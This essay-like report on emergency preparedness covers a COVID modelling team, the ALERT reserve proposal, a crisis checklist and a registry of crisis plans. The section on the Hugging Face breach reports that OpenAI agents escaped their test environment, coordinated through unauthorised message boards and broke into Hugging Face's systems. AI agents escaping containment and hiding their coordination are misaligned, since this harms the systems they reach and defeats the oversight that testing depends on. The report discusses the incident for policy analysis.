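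The team built a website that estimated true infection numbers in most countries and showed what might follow from a weak or strong response. The team soon had more requests for help than it could handle. It advised several regional governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling group at Africa's public health agency, but turned away the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people. Its study of which restrictions worked appeared in *Science* after about half a year. In Czechia, Kulveit helped design a contact-tracing system and later helped run a scientific advisory group for the government.

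Some of the work made little difference. Vaccine trials need infections near the trial sites, so the team forecast outbreaks months ahead for one manufacturer. Kulveit still thinks this was an excellent bet, but the virus was so widespread that the choice of site hardly mattered. The team also built a database of government restrictions with dozens of volunteers, then dropped it after another Oxford group, five minutes' walk away, released a similar one at about the same time.

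According to *How we failed* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022), the team surveyed people on how much they would dislike each restriction, so that governments could weigh that dislike against the benefits. Reviewers objected to the method, and the team removed the comparison to get the study published. In June 2020, the team believed it could warn Western countries of new waves about three months ahead with another $100,000 to $500,000. A large funder agreed to pay, but the University of Oxford couldn't take the money in a way that let the team hire forecasters in time, and the funder couldn't pay a charity it hadn't vetted. Funders in effective altruism, the team's own movement, declined.

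This is the team's own account, and Kulveit and Leech declare a conflict of interest over the funding. Even a sympathetic observer doubted that the project had caused a major change, such as preventing 10,000 deaths. Czechia did badly in the later waves, although Kulveit argues that its death rate was about average for eastern Europe after adjusting for differences in reporting. The country changed its health minister four times, and not all the ministers wanted outside advice. Others dispute the related claim that the online community where the team found many of its members had noticed the pandemic early. *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?* points out that shops in several North American cities had sold out of masks in January 2020, well before the first post about the pandemic on the community's main forum.

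The lessons about method have some independent support. *Retrospective on the IDM COVID response* (2025), a modelling institute's review of its own work, also rates forecasts below scenarios and a good picture of the current situation. One of the institute's most efficient tools still depended on a single person years later, so a field should check that more than one person can run any tool it plans to use in an emergency.

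### Reserve teams

Kulveit and Leech thought the project had worked only because its core members already knew each other. It mainly lacked people who could both do research and manage a project, and it would have done much better if the team had trained together beforehand. They therefore proposed a standing reserve called ALERT in *Case for emergency response teams* (2022).

ALERT would have 30 to 50 reservists, each at least 90 per cent likely to be able to switch to emergency work within two days. They would include scientists, managers, lawyers and people who know how governments work, perhaps in teams of five to ten. Once a year they would spend 7 to 14 days on an exercise or a minor real problem. Between emergencies, a small permanent staff would watch for trouble and maintain a legal organisation that could hire people and move money at once.

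The 90 per cent figure is less demanding than it sounds if teams have spare members. If each of eight members is available nine times out of ten, all eight will turn up only 43 per cent of the time, but at least six will do so 96 per cent of the time. This assumes that their absences are unrelated, but in a pandemic several might be ill or already working for a government. The exercises take ten days a year from each of 40 people, which costs $400,000 at the invented field's rate of $1,000 a day, so the plan depends on employers who will lend their staff.

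ALERT came close to starting. Later in 2022 it had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, and was far along in hiring a director. But it was relying on a grant from FTX, which went bankrupt that November. About three years later, Kulveit wrote that the grant never arrived and that other funders had refused to provide $200,000 to $500,000. He thought he could still create something similar with about $1 million.

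Sentinel, founded by the forecaster Nuño Sempere and the engineer Rai Sur, is the closest thing ALERT has to a successor. ALERT was mainly a large reserve with a small monitoring staff, while monitoring is the most developed part of Sentinel. In 2024, Sentinel had ten reservists and four forecasters who published a weekly report on global dangers. Its founders wanted about $346,000 for a year, with equal amounts for forecasting and emergency response. They hoped to repeat the success of VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that phoned pharmacies to find out which ones had COVID vaccines and kept better records than the state of California.

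Kulveit likes Sentinel's forecasting but expects its emergency response to do more harm than good. He has a rival design, ALERT, to promote, and since it never operated, nobody can compare the two. The disagreement still matters to a field with little money, because watching for trouble is useful even when others act on it, while a small response team can get in the way of people who know more.

### A checklist for the worst week

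A field can do much of this preparation without founding new organizations. In early 2026, a memo for people in AI policy warned of a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in the country. The memo reported that many colleagues expected such a moment within a few years, but planned to respond by flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew.

One memo recommends that every AI policy organisation choose its one to three most likely crises, write down specific tasks for each, and revise the list twice a year. Each organisation should then ask what it would wish it had already done if one of those crises began. People rarely have time to think once a crisis starts, so they fall back on what they know. Ben Bernanke, who led the US central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, had spent years studying the Great Depression. After 11 September 2001, American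 officials turned old reports on intelligence reform into law, but they also fell back on an older hostility to Iraq, which the memo criticises as a bad use of the moment.

The author admits that the choice of crises will probably be wrong and that their own plan was unfinished. A list of tasks can't replace Bernanke's years of study, and its main use may be to show what is missing. The list below is for the invented field after a serious accident with its technology.

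| Deadline | Task | What has to exist beforehand | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Reach all 40 researchers and decide whether to activate the team | A contact list, and a deputy who can decide if the director is away | List only |
| Day 2 | Eight people stop their other work | Agreement from their universities and funders | No |
| Day 3 | Publish two pages on what is known and what isn't | A template and a reviewer outside the team | No |
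| Day 7 | Offer officials the draft rules on reporting accidents | The draft, and officials who already know the field | Draft only |
| Day 14 | Hire outside specialists | An organisation that can sign contracts and pay within days | No |
| Day 90 | Stop, or approve another 90 days | Someone outside the team who makes the decision | No |

The last row is there because people can be slow to end an emergency. Kulveit and Leech recall that members of their community kept avoiding fairly safe outdoor activities in 2021, even after vaccination.

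Most of the gaps can be closed with a few weeks of administrative work. Building trust with officials takes longer, so the field would have to start meeting them in year 1, long before the roadmap's advice stage. Staying ready would cost about $100,000 a year, or 1 per cent of the budget: $20,000 for two people to spend a week on each revision, $56,000 for a seven-day exercise with the team of eight, and $25,000 for a tenth of one researcher's time with officials.

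### The Hugging Face breach

A real incident in July 2026 gave some idea of who had prepared. During an internal cybersecurity test, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated through unauthorised message boards, according to the Federation of American Scientists' announcement *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

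OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and also informed the EU's AI Office, which already existed to receive such reports, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. US state laws, by contrast, may be poorly equipped for this kind of event. Still, LawAI added "If We're Lucky" to its title, and one disclosure doesn't prove that the EU's law can reliably compel future ones.

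Some policy organisations had also prepared. The memo's author heard from people who said that plans inspired by it were very helpful in responding to the breach. This praise is second-hand and lacks detail, and people who found the plans useless had less reason to get in touch. METR published a brief independent investigation in August. Employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter asking for the means to slow AI development if necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a commentary that supports the letter, describes the breach as a further reason to worry but says the case for preparing to act was already strong.

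The White House sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing their most advanced models. The framework was officially voluntary, but *AI #179 Part 2*, an AI newsletter, calls it mandatory in practice. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited Congress around the same time, a reporter asked him whether Hugging Face had come up, and he answered "not really". Altman had an obvious interest in playing the subject down, but his answer doesn't suggest a policy window like those of 2001 or 2008.

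An earlier shock probably did more than the breach to prompt the framework. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and that companies with early access warned it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. In early June, more than a month before the breach, the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. A check before release may miss this sort of breach, because the agents escaped during the company's own testing. By early October, Congress had passed no law in response, and the White House's agreements with the companies were still voluntary.

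It is therefore hard to credit preparation with more than a quick report to one regulator and some better-organised days at a few policy groups, and OpenAI might have made the report anyway. The invented field could learn more from its next crisis if it kept a dated copy of its checklist and noted afterwards which tasks it carried out, which helped and which it had to improvise.

### Plans that nobody else has seen

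Even organisations with good checklists can duplicate each other's work and leave other tasks undone. Suppose six tasks are urgent and three organisations can each do two. If each organisation picks its two at random, each task has about a 30 per cent chance of being left out, because (2/3)³ is about 0.3. On average, nearly two of the six go undone while others are duplicated, even though the three organisations could have covered all six. The real result may be worse, since they are all likely to choose the most visible tasks. The two Oxford teams that built the same COVID database are an example of this duplication.

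Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same weakness among AI companies. Their safety policies set out which test results will make them tighten security or withhold a model, but mostly cover prevention inside one company. If prevention fails, regulators, cloud providers and other companies don't know what the others will do, and may first discuss it during the crisis.

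Companies have reasons to keep their crisis plans vague. Everyone benefits from a coordinated response, but a company that commits to one loses some freedom and may have to pay for staff on standby. Vague plans also leave more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha cites laboratory games about climate change in which players stopped investing enough to prevent a catastrophe when they weren't sure where the danger threshold lay, even though they all wanted to avoid it.

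Mengesha proposes a registry of crisis response plans. A public authority would publish a set of crisis scenarios, and companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, at what point and with what resources. The authority would look for gaps and duplicated work, run exercises and keep sensitive plans confidential. Organisations that filed good plans might get easier access to public computing power, and those that failed to act on their plans could forfeit a bond.

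Other dangerous fields have parts of such a system. Governments must report certain outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a set time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for describing accidents. China has started to include AI in its general emergency system. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a standards committee issued a guide for AI services that September.

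Nobody has tried the registry, and Mengesha acknowledges that it could fail. The scenarios could be wrong, organisations could file plans they don't intend to carry out, and everyone could feel safer than they are. Rival countries are unlikely to join. Mengesha would therefore start small, with a few willing organisations, a set of scenarios, someone to review the plans and regular exercises. The invented field could do this in an afternoon with two neighbouring fields and a government department, by comparing what each intends to do on days 1 to 14.

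### The case against standing ready

The field may prepare for the wrong crisis. According to *Thomas A. Birkland*, a Scholars Strategy Network profile of his research, the US government's shift in focus after 11 September 2001 weakened its ability to manage disasters, as Hurricane Katrina revealed in 2005. That is a strong reason not to let one vivid threat dominate the budget. The risk matters less for the invented field's checklist, because four of its six rows (days 1, 2, 14 and 90) would be the same after a sudden ban or the loss of a major funder. The field should close the gaps in those four rows first, as in capability-based planning.

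False alarms can damage a field's credibility. The memo's author worries that people who sound the alarm too early will make officials less willing to listen to anyone else, though fear of looking foolish is more likely to make people raise it too late. Kulveit and Leech seem undecided, since they want a "relatively low" threshold for activating a team but also write that the bar for activating ALERT should be high. A field can have both if it uses a low threshold for private steps and a high one for public steps. It could check its contact list and update its draft at the first alarm, but wait for better evidence before telling a minister that there is an emergency. In the earlier example, seven alarms in ten were false. A field could tolerate that rate if it responded privately, but issuing a press release for each alarm would do severe damage.

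Politicians in a hurry can also pass bad laws. Less than two weeks after announcing its voluntary process in June, the Trump administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins attribute this kind of reaction to a lack of preparation. Officials without technical staff, agreed tests or prepared options may only be able to ban a technology or tolerate it. They may also deal with whatever risks they happen to have heard about, which the two call "governance by streetlight".

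Having options ready would help a field act in a crisis, but a proposal that has waited years for one may pass with less scrutiny than it would get in normal times. The PATRIOT Act is an example. The field could ask critics to review its draft rules now, while there is time to argue, and include an expiry date. An expiry date is only partial protection, since Congress repeatedly extended several PATRIOT Act powers that had one.

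Keeping researchers ready for a crisis takes them away from long-term work, mostly when they are activated. Activating eight researchers for 90 days costs about $500,000, five times as much as a year of standby. If the field does this every second year, standby and activation together use about 3.5 per cent of the budget. By the field's usual rule, an activation is worthwhile if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of achieving something worth $5 million.

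Emergency work also burdens some researchers more than others. Kulveit gave up a year of AI safety work to work on the pandemic. He and Leech see doctoral students as a natural choice for a reserve because they can change projects at short notice. But a student who spends 90 days on an emergency finishes 90 days later, often without pay for the extra time. The invented field could fill most of its eight places with senior staff and extend the funding of any student who serves.
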